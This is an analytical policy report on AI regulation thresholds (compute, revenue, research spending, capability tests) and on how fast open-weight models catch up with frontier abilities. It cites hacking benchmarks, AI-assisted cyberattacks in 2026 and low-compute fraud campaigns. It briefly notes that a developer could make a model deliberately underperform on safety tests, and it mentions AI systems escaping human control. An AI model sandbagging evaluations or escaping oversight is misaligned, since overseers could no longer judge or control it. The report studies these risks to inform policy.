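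No compute threshold applies, so a small public chatbot can face more requirements than a powerful model that a company uses only internally. The hiring firm would probably fall outside the measures because it sells to employers, though China's personal information law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions that greatly affect them. Amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 added general provisions on AI ethics and risk monitoring but no size threshold for generative services.

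The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 346 generative services had completed the filing process by the end of March 2025, so checks before launch can evidently be run on a large scale. But the Chinese state uses these checks partly to control speech, and it doesn't face the lawsuits or open lobbying that Colorado faced. Its experience is therefore weak evidence of whether Colorado's impact assessments would have reduced discrimination at a bearable cost.

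### Unworkable, or never tried

Opponents of broad prior duties can read these retreats as proof that such duties do not work. In Colorado, the governor, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor promised changes within weeks. CBS News' *Colorado lawmakers pass new AI Act after years-long battle* (2026) quotes Senate minority leader Lisa Frizell as saying that the 2024 act would have chilled investment and "actually ran some off". The EU has far more staff and money than Colorado, but it could not get its standards ready in time either.

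Supporters of the duties blame lobbying. Rodriguez told a Senate committee in May 2026 that the 2024 act could not withstand the "massive amounts of money" technology companies were spending (News From The States, 2026). After the special session, Oduro had argued that the delay gave the industry another chance to weaken the act or have it repealed (*In Delaying Its AI Law, Colorado Shows Tech Lobby's Power*, 2025).

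The evidence that the duties were unworkable is weaker than it looks. No company ever had to complete an impact assessment under Colorado's act, so nobody knows what one would have cost or whether it would have caught a biased tool. Companies may well have left the state because they feared the law, as Frizell says, but they could have misjudged what it would cost them. The EU's problem was mainly that the standards had not been written. A company cannot easily show that it meets an unwritten standard, which is a good reason to wait for the standard but does not show that the duty is impossible. Legislators postponed the duties instead of repealing them, which suggests that they also thought the duties could work later.

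The deal in Colorado failed over liability after the fact, which many opponents of prior duties say they prefer. That also fits badly with the idea that prior duties were the main obstacle. If Rodriguez described the industry's position accurately, companies chose to keep the 2024 act, including its impact assessments, rather than accept a new risk of paying someone else's share of the damages. They may have been betting that they could get the act repealed later, as they did, so their choice does not prove that they found the assessments tolerable.

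Lobbying clearly mattered, but it does not explain everything. Consumer advocates also lobbied hard, as Tech Policy Press' *Inside the Lobbying Blitz Over Colorado's AI Law* (2025) describes, and Polis had doubts before the bill passed. The replacement, SB 26-189, differs in part from what companies or the governor had asked for. The 2024 letter proposed ending advance disclosure and redefining the right of appeal as a complaint to the attorney general, whereas SB 26-189 keeps notices and lets people ask the deployer for a human review. In Europe, the developers of the largest models have the most money to spend on lobbying, yet the Omnibus did not postpone the rules written for them. Heavy spending also does not show that a company's objection is false, since a firm would also lobby against a law that really was unworkable.

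The most plausible explanation is that the EU's timetable was unworkable, and that in Colorado lobbyists used real doubts about a complicated act to get it repealed. Neither place has tested whether broad duties imposed in advance prevent harm. Colorado's attorney general must report each year from January 2028 on enforcement of the new act, but the reports will cover notices and reviews, because the state no longer requires impact assessments. The EU's high-risk rules could provide better evidence after December 2027, although many of the hiring tools on sale by then may be old enough to be exempt.

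## Whether compute, revenue or testing can find the dangerous models

The case for exempting ordinary developers depends on identifying dangerous models, preferably before anyone can use them. Legislators have mostly relied on numbers that are easy to write into a statute, such as 10^26 training operations or $500 million in revenue, but neither measures danger. Tests of a model's capabilities come closer, though developers can usually run them only after training. The table compares the main measures.

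| Trigger | What it measures | When the answer is known | Usual error | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Arithmetic done in training | Before training, as an estimate | Misses efficient models and catches more ordinary ones each year | Cloud providers, in part |
| Training cost | Money spent on training a model | Before training, as an estimate | Unclear when several companies contribute | Accountants, if the law says which costs count |
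| Revenue | Sales | After the year ends | Misses rich laboratories with nothing to sell | Auditors and tax authorities |
| Research spending | Scale of a company's AI work | When the company sets its budget | Misses dangerous models from small companies | Auditors |
| Tested capability | What the model can do | Mostly after training | Misses abilities the testers fail to bring out | Experts with access to the model |
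| Designation | A regulator's judgement | When the regulator decides | Late or unpredictable | Courts |

### Estimating training compute

Developers can estimate a model's training compute with a short formula:

C ≈ 6ND

C is the number of operations, N is the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word), and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 6 is roughly the number of operations training takes per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about four more.

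Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, at six operations per parameter per token. Epoch AI gives the same figure for a model in Meta's Llama 3 family. That is below the EU's 10^25 threshold for systemic risk, but the same design trained on 24 trillion tokens would reach it.

Some larger models also stay below the line, because they use only a fraction of their parameters for each token. Only these active parameters count towards N. A model with a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, takes 9 × 10^24 operations to train on 30 trillion tokens. Counting all trillion parameters by mistake would give 1.8 × 10^26, above even the American line.

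Experts sometimes call much smaller models "frontier" too. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), which Governor Newsom requested after vetoing SB 1047, named Alibaba's QwQ-32B among the frontier models of March 2025. A model with 32 billion parameters would need about 52 trillion training tokens to reach the EU's compute threshold, and ten times as many to reach California's.

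The formula describes one simple training run, but real development is more complicated. Ball and Ramakrishnan list questions that a statute would have to answer. Does the computing used to generate artificial training data count? If a run fails and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, does the repeated part count twice? If a model keeps learning while people use it, does all of that use count as training? Two states with the same threshold might answer differently, and a company near the threshold would have reason to prefer the answer that kept it below.

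Even the simplest of these choices, which stages of training to count, has become harder. Heim and Koessler recommended in 2024 that regulators count only the large initial training run, because later training usually added only about 1% more compute. A year later, Ball and Ramakrishnan reported that industry observers thought the later stages took 10 to 20% of the total. California also counts fine-tuning, which now looks like the better choice.

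It is difficult to check how much compute a developer reports using. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that none of the EU, the United States and Britain had set up an independent technical means of doing so. Cloud companies' billing records could help, but each provider sees only its own customers, and the records don't cover a developer's private data centres. Ansari also reviews proposals for tamper-proof meters on the chips, which by one estimate would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread.

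When a company discloses too little for outsiders to calculate a language model's compute, Epoch AI infers it from benchmark scores. In a trial on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method estimated 2 × 10^25 for the Llama model mentioned above, about three times the true figure, which wrongly put the model over the EU's threshold. It made the same mistake with Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B. An error of that size may not matter much for studying trends, but it would decide whether a developer owed the EU's strictest duties, so a regulator needs the developer's own records.

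### How many models a fixed line catches

Epoch AI has identified 33 publicly known models, released or announced by about mid-2025, that it thinks took at least 10^25 operations to train. It calls ten of these speculative, and it could not rule out another 22. In May 2026 it listed only three models above the American threshold of 10^26, and it had earlier estimated one of them, GPT-4.5, at 6.4 × 10^25, which is below that threshold.

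The number of models above the compute thresholds will probably grow quickly. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030, counting a model as notable if it is state of the art, highly cited or otherwise historically significant. Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from trends in investment, chip prices and training time, then assumed that other developers' models would be spread out below it much as they had been since 2010. The result is sensitive to those trends. Epoch expects 61 such models by 2030 if investment stalls and 528 if it booms. For the EU's lower threshold, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* projects 103 to 306 models by the end of 2028.

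So far Epoch's forecast looks too high. Its central projection was about ten models above 10^26 by 2026, but its list had three that May. Secrecy may explain some of the shortfall, since developers often publish too little for anyone to estimate their models' compute. Some of it also arose because laboratories found that they could improve smaller models with better training after the initial run.

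A fixed line still catches more models each year for several reasons:

- The biggest training runs keep growing. Epoch AI puts the growth at roughly five times a year since 2020, and the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations. Other developers follow a year or two behind.
- Computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler put the cost of a 10^26 run at about $70 million in 2024, by their own account an optimistic figure, and cite a study that found the computing power a dollar buys doubling every 2.1 years. At that rate the same run would cost about $10 million in 2030.
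- More organisations train large models, and a model that has crossed the line never drops back below it.

The Center for Data Innovation calls over-inclusion a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose no risk close to catastrophic. Ball and Ramakrishnan worry more that it will distract regulators who already have too few technical staff. The 10^25 list offers some support for both complaints. It includes Inflection-2, a 2023 model that barely reached the threshold, and the video generators Sora, Veo 2 and Veo 3. These generators won't help anyone grow a virus. They can produce harmful deepfakes, but so can much smaller models.

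The burden depends less on the number of models than on the number of companies, which Epoch did not forecast. If 25 developers built those 200 models, California would receive at most 25 safety frameworks, and the revenue threshold would exempt some of those developers. Covering too many models is more burdensome in the EU, where a developer has to evaluate each model with systemic risk, although it can argue that its model is not among the most advanced.

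Regulators could also raise the compute threshold. Ansari cites Erben and colleagues' recommendation to raise the EU's threshold to 10^26 and review it periodically. A threshold set at a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run would rise automatically, and in Epoch AI's central scenario only about 11 notable models would exceed it in 2030. But raising the threshold would keep the list of covered models short whether or not the models dropped from it had become safe.

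### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is "a very crude proxy for risk". Their case for using it is that more compute usually makes a model better at predicting text it has not seen, better prediction usually makes it more capable, and more capable models usually pose more risk. Each step has exceptions, and risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can defend itself.

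There are large exceptions to the link between training compute and capability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) argues that OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 on less compute than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, including coding. A compute threshold set between the two would have covered only GPT-4.5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model without making it markedly better than smaller rivals. Small models that learn from large ones weaken the link further.

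Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, questioned in 2024 whether training compute was a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds might quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker identifies some relevant problems but misjudges what the thresholds are for. In their view, a crude measure should trigger only light duties that a regulator can later lift, such as notifying the authorities and testing the model. Any heavier duties should then depend on the test results. They compare this to the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess their risks, even though some of those platforms may be harmless.

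This answers the complaint about over-inclusion fairly well, because the developer of a harmless model that is wrongly flagged only has to send a notification and run some tests. It does much less about a dangerous model below the threshold, which nobody tests. In 2024, Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, giving regulators time to adjust. But that September, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small reasoning model that Ball and Ramakrishnan say could beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. They think it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold.

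Bommasani and colleagues call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary" and advise legislators to decide what a rule is for before choosing a number. A rule meant to record harm from popular products might count users, while one meant to give early warning of new abilities might count computing operations. They also want governments to be able to replace the measure as well as change the number. California's 2025 law only partly follows this advice, because changing its definitions would take a new law.

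### Training cost and revenue

Because computing gets cheaper, a fixed cost threshold, such as the $100 million in SB 1047, allows developers to use more compute over time before regulation applies. At the prices Heim and Koessler used, $100 million bought about 1.4 × 10^26 operations in 2024 and would buy about 10^27 in 2030. The rising compute limit protects small developers from a limit set for an earlier generation of models, but it would also exempt a dangerous model that had become cheap to build.

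It can be hard to work out what a model cost. In *To Help AI Startups Compete, Use Revenue-based Thresholds*, written for Andreessen Horowitz, Appenzeller and Perault (2025) ask what a developer has spent if it puts $10 million into fine-tuning a model that cost another company $40 million to train.

Appenzeller and Perault give the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company that made one of its smaller reasoning models by training one of Meta's Llama models on worked solutions from DeepSeek's own larger model. They estimate that the final training run probably cost less than $1,000, the research behind those solutions cost millions, and all the related research at DeepSeek and Meta cost nearly $1 billion. A statute could specify which costs count, as SB 1047 tried to do. But they estimate that up to 90% of a model's true cost comes before the final run, so a narrow definition could exclude most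 of it.

They prefer a revenue threshold, because a company with large sales can afford lawyers and auditors. A Colorado proposal would have set the threshold at $5 million, which they say would catch many start-ups. A Texas proposal set it at $100 billion, which they think would still separate large companies from small ones. But in May 2025, when they were writing, that figure would have exempted OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the main companies frontier rules are meant to cover.

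Appenzeller and Perault object that compute and cost thresholds treat inputs as if they were actual harms. Revenue is at least as poor a measure of harm, since selling more subscriptions does not make a model more dangerous. It is a good measure of who can pay for compliance, so it makes sense as a second condition, which is how California uses it. A revenue threshold alone would cover a supermarket chain that trained a small model to forecast demand, but not a well-funded laboratory with no sales.

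### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan would set the threshold at $1 billion in research spending, counting what a developer spent in the previous calendar year or plans to spend in the current one. A developer above the threshold therefore knows that the law applies before it has chosen a design or started training.

A spending trigger avoids several of the problems with counting operations. A large laboratory could not escape it by making a small, efficient model. It would also cover a system that ran hundreds of small models in parallel, each well below any compute threshold. Lawyers would not have to argue about when an updated model becomes a new one. The company could report at regular intervals on any major new abilities or dangerous tendencies it had found, and sooner if it was about to do something especially risky.

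A company might try to split its research among several subsidiaries, each spending less than $1 billion. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts already have ways to treat related companies as one in bankruptcy, labour and banking law. They count only five to ten American firms at the frontier, so it would be easy to notice if one suddenly split into smaller companies.

The more serious objection is that a small company might build something dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede that their approach may not be adequate if dangerous abilities spread widely. They write that "we do not have any very good answer" about how to regulate AI systems behind the frontier. They suggest spending heavily to protect critical infrastructure and doubt that governments could control who owns powerful models without threatening personal liberty. They would still want special rules for the leading companies,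 since new kinds of danger are likely to appear there first.

If the aim is to learn about those new dangers early, research spending seems a better trigger than compute or revenue. It identifies the companies doing the most advanced work, whatever their methods and whether or not they have anything to sell, but it is a poor way to find every model that could help someone make a weapon. Ball and Ramakrishnan also consider a compromise in which one model above 10^26 operations would bring a developer's whole business under the rules. California's SB 53, which Newsom signed nearly three months after their paper appeared, is close to this because its safety frameworks also cover internal use and the security of model parameters.

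### Testing and designation

An early version of SB 1047 would have tried to catch efficient models by their performance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* describes the May 2024 text as covering any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough compute that it could reasonably be expected to match what 10^26 operations achieved in 2024, judged by common benchmarks. Legislators later replaced the performance test with the $100 million cost test. Meeting either condition was enough in the May version, but the final bill covered only models that met both the compute and cost tests. The priority had shifted from catching every relevant model to avoiding unnecessary coverage.

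The May version would have required developers to predict a model's scores before training it. General benchmarks are also an imperfect guide to danger, since a model could do well on school mathematics and poorly on questions about pathogens. Specialist tests are more relevant but take longer. Heim and Koessler say evaluators should fine-tune and otherwise enhance a model before testing it, to bring out as much of its ability as possible. A hurried test may therefore make a model look safer than it is. Because a first filter has to work early and with little effort, Heim and Koessler would keep capability tests for the second stage.

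The Center for Data Innovation wants to define the category by capability from the start. It asks Congress to have CAISI, the federal testing office, write a definition based on dangerous abilities and update it regularly in consultation with industry. This could keep the category small and relevant, but developers planning a training run would still have to guess whether the resulting model would qualify. A compute threshold could apply until the model is tested, and a model found harmless could then be exempt from further duties.

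None of this helps with an untested model below the compute threshold. The European Commission can designate such a model individually, on criteria that include the number of parameters and the quality or size of the training data, but it first has to notice the model. It has some chance of doing so because developers of general-purpose models above about 10^23 operations must write technical documentation, which regulators can ask to see. The American state laws require nothing from developers below 10^26, so a state regulator with the power to designate models would have much less information.

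Designation would also be easier to challenge in US courts. According to *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, agencies can change a definition faster than Congress can and usually know the subject better, but courts have more grounds for striking down an agency's rule than a statute. Recent Supreme Court decisions have increased this risk, because judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. Congress could reduce the risk by writing the broad definition itself and clearly authorising an agency to set the numbers.

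### Thresholds for halting superintelligence

People who want to stop the development of superintelligence have proposed some of the lowest compute thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares the thresholds in four proposed international agreements, by Scher and colleagues, Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Aguirre. These proposals and existing laws treat the same amount of computing differently.

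| Training operations | Where the line appears | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | Scher and colleagues | Monitoring |
| 10^23 | EU | Basic duties for general-purpose models |
| 10^24 | Scher and colleagues | Ban |
| 10^25 | EU | Evaluation, incident reports and security |
| 10^25 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Licence |
| 10^25 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Ban |
| 10^26 | California, New York, Illinois | Mainly published documents and incident reports |
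| 10^27 | Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Ban |

A single Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a year performs about 10^22 operations, so Scher and colleagues would monitor training runs that a small university group could afford. The 70-billion-parameter model in the first example is more than six times over the limit above which they would ban training, but below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

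Heim and Koessler suggest that, other things being equal, stricter rules should have higher thresholds, so that they burden fewer harmless projects. A ban at 10^24 combines a strict rule with a low threshold, which makes sense only if missing one project could be catastrophic enough to justify stopping thousands of harmless ones. Better training methods reduce the compute that a dangerous model needs, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that a threshold meant to prevent dangerous abilities would have to fall over time. Erben and colleagues want the EU's threshold to rise, partly because they want it to serve a different purpose.

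A very low compute threshold is also hard to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten find that a data centre with at least 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips is usually detectable if nobody tries to hide it, partly because satellites can see its cooling towers. A thousand chips need only cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket. A hundred fit inside a 12-metre container that looks much like any other from outside, and they could perform more than 10^24 operations within months.

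## How soon cheaper models gain the same abilities

A capability threshold protects people only while models below it lack dangerous abilities. If a small model can later do what a frontier model does today, it poses the same danger, but its developer has no extra duties. Governor Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, and some people conclude that safety rules should cover every developer. The case for doing so depends on how fast these abilities spread to small models and on what rules for their developers could do about it.

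### Why the same ability gets cheaper

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls for two reasons. Chips improve, so a dollar buys more operations, and algorithms improve, so developers need fewer operations. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, combine the two in one equation:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the money spent on training compute, f_h turns money into operations, and f_a turns operations into performance, p. Both functions rise over time. Training a program to recognise images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

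Pilz and colleagues report that the computing power a dollar buys doubled about every two years, while better algorithms halved the compute needed for image recognition every nine months. At those rates, a rival could match a $100 million language model for about $2.2 million after three years and for less than $50,000 after six. A model that now takes 10^26 operations to train would take about 6 × 10^24 in three years, below both the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the American threshold. Language models may improve faster or slower than that, but they have also been getting cheaper.

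Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. The access effect is that more people can afford a given ability, and the performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model. Suppose a large laboratory, a mid-sized company and a hobbyist each have a constant budget. The laboratory is the first to build a model that can find serious flaws in software. The company builds one later and the hobbyist later still, but by then the laboratory's newest model can do a good deal more. In practice the leaders also raise their spending and keep some methods secret, which widens their lead.

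The performance effect supports having a threshold, because regulators who watch the largest developers will usually see a new dangerous ability first. But the access effect limits what it can achieve, since the ability soon reaches people nobody is watching. Pilz and colleagues accept both points, writing that overseeing the largest developers helps with the most severe risks "at least for a time".

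The advantage of leading models shrinks on tasks where further improvement is of little use. Programs could already read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so a better model adds almost nothing and others catch up. Some harmful abilities may follow the same pattern. A fraudster has little reason to want a better cloned voice once the one they have fools most listeners.

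Small developers can improve their models without waiting for better chips and algorithms. Distillation, or training on a larger model's answers, lets them benefit from expensive research without repeating it. Further training of an existing model can also improve it substantially. When the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said the model had the same base as GLM-5.2 and that "every gain comes from post-training", according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

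Developers and users can also improve a model's results after training by letting it reason for longer, make several attempts or use software tools. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability that requires 10^26 training operations when a model answers in one pass might require only 10^24 when it does more computing per answer. The user pays for that extra computing with every answer, which is expensive for a company with millions of customers but may not matter to someone who needs a few very good answers.

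In some fields, a specialised model needs very little compute to train. Pilz and colleagues cite AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and took about 10^20 operations to train. That is a millionth of the American threshold, or about four days on one A100 chip at full speed. AlphaFold is a tool for ordinary science, but they warn that similar tools could help someone develop a biological weapon. They still expect most dangerous abilities to appear first in large general-purpose models.

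### How far behind the cheaper models are

Open-weight models trailed closed ones by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026, according to Epoch AI, which compares models using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch counted back to the last date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. The average gap grows to six months if the open model's estimated score has to be higher than that of the model it is catching up with. Between January 2023 and October 2025, the average gap was three months.

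Epoch AI thinks its method may understate the gap between open models and the leading ones. Leading companies do not always release their best models, and open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers cannot study in advance. *How far behind are open models*, which compares results on 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones.

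In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking ability on 70 short tasks and a simulated company network. The network attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best models from February and got about as far into the network as Claude Opus 4.5, released the previous November. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months between open-weight models and the frontier.

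AISI's simulated networks have no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might not be able to break into a well-guarded company. But AISI also did little to draw out the open models' full abilities, so its results probably understate them slightly. CAISI, the American testing office, also judged GLM-5.2 similar to a model from February in hacking ability and to one from December 2025 in overall ability.

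| Who measured, and when | What they tested | Lag behind the frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | General ability of models that fit on a consumer graphics card | A year or less |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability of open-weight models | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months for the best open model |
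| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Reasoning about furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking, on a combined index | 6 to 7 months |

These figures come from different tests, so the October result does not show that the gap in hacking has widened since July. They all show a lag of months. The lag is longer for models that can run on a home computer.

Open models can also be much cheaper to use. At advertised prices, a full attempt at AISI's network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

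Some of these models fall well below the legal thresholds. Epoch AI estimates that the Chinese company Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released in January 2026. That is about a seventeenth of the American threshold and just over half the EU's. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch AI's index, while OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored 150, a difference well within the margin of error. An estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative puts GPT-5's compute at about eleven times Kimi K2.5's. A developer can therefore come close to the previous year's frontier without having any obligations under the American state laws.

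### What small models can already do

An attacker may not need a model anywhere near the frontier. *Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) looks at models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which increasingly run on consumer devices. Puri, a researcher at the American think tank RAND, collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and worked out how large a model had to be to reach a given average score on six tests. The size needed to average 35% fell about tenfold in a year.

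A score of 35% is not very high, since the best model on the list reached 52%. Puri also accepts that some developers may train their models to do well on benchmarks without making them much more useful.

In the second part of the study, Puri estimated how much computing a harmful campaign would take. Puri broke down past cases of disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes into the text, images and audio an attacker would have to produce, then measured the computing needed to generate each item. Puri repeated the calculation with different assumptions about length, quality and model size. Nearly all the campaigns could run on consumer-grade hardware, and a small cluster of older chips would be enough even on the highest estimates.

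The simulation measures computing power, so it does not show that the campaigns would succeed. A fraudster also needs phone numbers, bank accounts and people who believe the story. Puri admits that nobody has fully proved that small models are good enough for every campaign, but cites experiments suggesting that they are good enough for some. In one, people could tell computer-generated faces from real ones only about 60% of the time. In another, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were more politically persuasive than a human control group, and as persuasive as many larger models. Regulating frontier models now gives little or no warning of this kind of deception, because cheap models are already capable of it.

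Lowering the compute limits enough to stop the harmful campaigns would disrupt a lot of academic and business work. Puri measured the computing needed for some ordinary tasks: recognising objects for self-driving cars, predicting protein structures, transcribing calls to customer centres, detecting spam and training a recommendation engine. Every one of them needed more computing than any of the campaigns did. The computing used for a single typical academic experiment could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

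This finding counts most against limits on who may buy or use computing power, such as export controls. It applies less to a training threshold, because legislators can confine one to general-purpose models, excluding a recommendation engine however much computing it used. But training a language model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, and a threshold that caught it would also catch many harmless models of the same size. The same model might also write fraudulent emails for one user and answer a shop's customers for another.

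Puri concludes that low-compute models need different rules, such as tests of what a model can do, but warns that a dishonest developer could make a model perform badly on them on purpose. Puri also suggests watermarks, better education about AI, and defensive tools such as detectors for cloned voices.

### The attacks of autumn 2026

Criminals began using cheap models for hacking on a noticeable scale in 2026. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers used software that security professionals had built to test their clients' defences, and ran it with what the agency called "cheap, capable open models" or with commercial models that resellers had illegally given them access to. One such tool was reportedly behind an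 attack on the European Commission in October.

The NCSC said that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools offered no ability a typical attacker could not already get. AI made the attacks faster, cheaper and more thorough. The agency said that "nearly everything" it had seen "can be prevented by implementing cyber security best practice". The attacks are fairly easy to detect for now because the tools generate a lot of conspicuous network activity, though future versions may be stealthier.

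This is good evidence that abilities below the threshold cause harm. It is weaker evidence for regulating every developer, since by the NCSC's account most victims could have protected themselves with measures that security experts already recommend. But many organisations have ignored that advice for years, and AI has made ignoring it more dangerous. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that NCSC chief executive Richard Horne said earlier in November that attackers could now exploit, on a huge scale, weaknesses that organisations had tolerated "for far too long".

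The resold access is a separate problem from open models, because it involved attackers using closed models through accounts that the developers could in principle find and shut down. Requiring large developers to check their customers' identities might help with those attackers, but it would do nothing about someone running a downloaded model on their own machine.

Frontier models have also improved since September. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that on 1 December the NCSC announced that two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built, and called this "a significant step up in cyber capability". If open models stay four to seven months behind, attackers could have similar abilities by the summer of 2027. AISI warns that its earlier measurements do not predict whether open models will match the latest jumps.

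### Using the lag to prepare

One reply to the problem of spread is that rules at the frontier give people time to adapt. Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, calls the period before an ability becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer". During this period, as in Greg Brockman's "defenders window", people can prepare for what attackers will soon be able to do.

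Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want governments to track chips, guard model parameters and build in safeguards to keep malicious people from using models that could help cause a catastrophe. Toner thinks this can work for what she calls a frontier target, such as knowing who is training the most advanced systems, because those systems always need enormous resources. She thinks it works badly for restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, because models with that ability get cheaper every year.

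She compares the problem to a world in which a nuclear weapon needs less and less uranium. At first, governments would have to watch only a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* points out that controlling real nuclear weapons has taken decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and was possible at all partly because they depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck.

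Toner would rather use the time to strengthen defences. Governments could help power companies and hospitals improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and prepare to produce vaccines quickly. She also thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the open release of new abilities, and that better testing can lengthen it by showing sooner that a dangerous ability is coming. Preparation can then start before any model fully has the ability, so the buffer may be longer than the lags that AISI and Epoch AI measure.

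The plan's main weakness is that the time may be too short. Toner wrote in 2025 that an ability often took only a couple of years to get from a world-class computing cluster to a laptop's gaming chip. That August, Epoch AI estimated that it took a year or less to reach consumer hardware. In six months a software company can fix many flaws, but a hospital cannot replace all its old equipment and nobody can build new vaccine factories. Even fixing flaws carries a risk. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update.

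Pilz and colleagues suggest that defenders could use better AI than attackers have. This is less promising in biology than in software, and even in software, organisations have to install and trust the defensive tools. An NCSC technology chief recently warned that AI would probably help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

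Open models can also help defenders. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself during a security breach. But the article also quotes a critic who says a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can.

Frontier rules also do not guarantee that anyone will use the buffer. California's law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, but it does not require a water company to improve its security or pay for the work. Toner is less hopeful about AI systems that escape human control, because people have much less experience adapting to that kind of danger.

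### Criminals and foreign developers

Another reply is that rules on small developers would miss the most important targets. Criminals who already break hacking laws will not complete risk assessments, and many of the best open models come from foreign companies, such as Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. The state laws are written to cover any frontier developer whose models people in the state can use. Legislators could write a law for smaller models the same way, but California would struggle to collect a fine from a developer in China.

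Uren (2026) draws a similar conclusion about Anthropic's restricted model in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*. He reads a June 2026 warning from the Five Eyes countries' cybersecurity agencies as a sign that the agencies no longer think governments can keep powerful hacking abilities from people who would misuse them.

This reply is a good answer to the claim that licensing every small American developer would have stopped the autumn attacks. But a safety rule for developers is aimed at the people who supply a tool, as a law on selling explosives is aimed more at shops than at bombers. If an American start-up were about to publish the first open model that could seriously help someone make a biological weapon, a rule binding that start-up could prevent a great deal of harm, but if an equally capable Chinese model were already available, the same rule would mostly burden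 the start-up.

Foreign developers are also open to some influence. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 while it finished safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking it as the best open-weight model for hacking, so the delay gave defenders weeks or months at most. American policy also has a gap, because the White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly did not cover open models as of August.

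The reply also doesn't apply to rules on deployers. Colorado can require an employer in Denver that ranks job applicants with a Chinese open model to explain its decisions. But the case for that rule rests on what happens to the applicants, and it would be just as strong if cheaper models never gained the abilities of frontier models.

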